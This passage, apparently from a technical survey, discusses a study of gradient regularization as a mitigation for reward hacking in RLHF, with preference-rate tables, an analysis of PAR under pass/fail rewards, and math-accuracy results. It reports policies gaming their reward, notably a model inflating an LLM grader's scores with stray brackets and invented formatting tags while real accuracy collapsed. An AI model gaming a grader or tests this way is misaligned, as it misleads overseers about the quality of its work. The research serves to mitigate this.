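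Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared length of the policy gradient, which steers training toward flatter regions of the reward. They argue that hacks often sit on sharp peaks, where a slight change in the policy makes the score drop, while real quality should change more smoothly. To estimate the penalty's effect, their method computes the gradient, moves the parameters a small step along it, and computes the gradient again. In one experiment this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

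They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on general instructions and tuned the strength of each restraint separately. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4.1 nano preferred the policy's response over the dataset's reference answer. GPT-4.1 nano had also supplied the preferences used to train the reward model.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
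| No restraint | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

These runs used a variant of GRPO, which has no critic, so the gains did not depend on stabilizing one. That makes the method interesting for critic-free training, where PAR helps least. However, the mathematical argument for the method assumes continuous actions and a smoothly varying true reward, while a language model chooses discrete tokens.

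One could combine gradient regularization with PAR, but their benefits might not add together. Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularization, their method, could favor a flat region where the reward is wrong, in which case a small gradient would be misleading. PAR flattens the reward for both high-scoring hacks and excellent responses, so the gradient would be less useful for telling them apart.

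### When the reward is pass or fail

For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with a checker that returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, which leaves PAR no high scores to compress. If the reference response failed, PAR gives a pass 0.73 and a fail 0.50. If the reference response passed, it gives 0.50 and 0.27. The gap is 0.23 in both cases, so PAR only shrinks the reward and shifts it by a constant for each prompt. In PPO, this has much the same effect as making the KL penalty about 4.3 times as strong. GRPO's normalization removes this effect. Any other increasing function would also only relabel the two values, so a program that tricks the tests would still get the same reward as one that works.

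PAR also loses its influence on trade-offs between prompts, because passing an easy problem earns the same reward as passing a hard one. This can matter, as Ackermann and colleagues found when they trained a 1.5B model on competition mathematics with a rule-based checker. Without regularization, accuracy on the hardest categories fell from 15.2% after 250 steps to 14.3% after 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. With gradient regularization, accuracy rose in both groups.

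A bounded reward can also fail badly when the checker is a language model. In another of their experiments, a small model, given the correct answer, graded answers to grade-school math problems from 1 to 5. The policy learned to inflate its grades with stray brackets and invented formatting tags. Without regularization, the 1.5B policy's real accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization.
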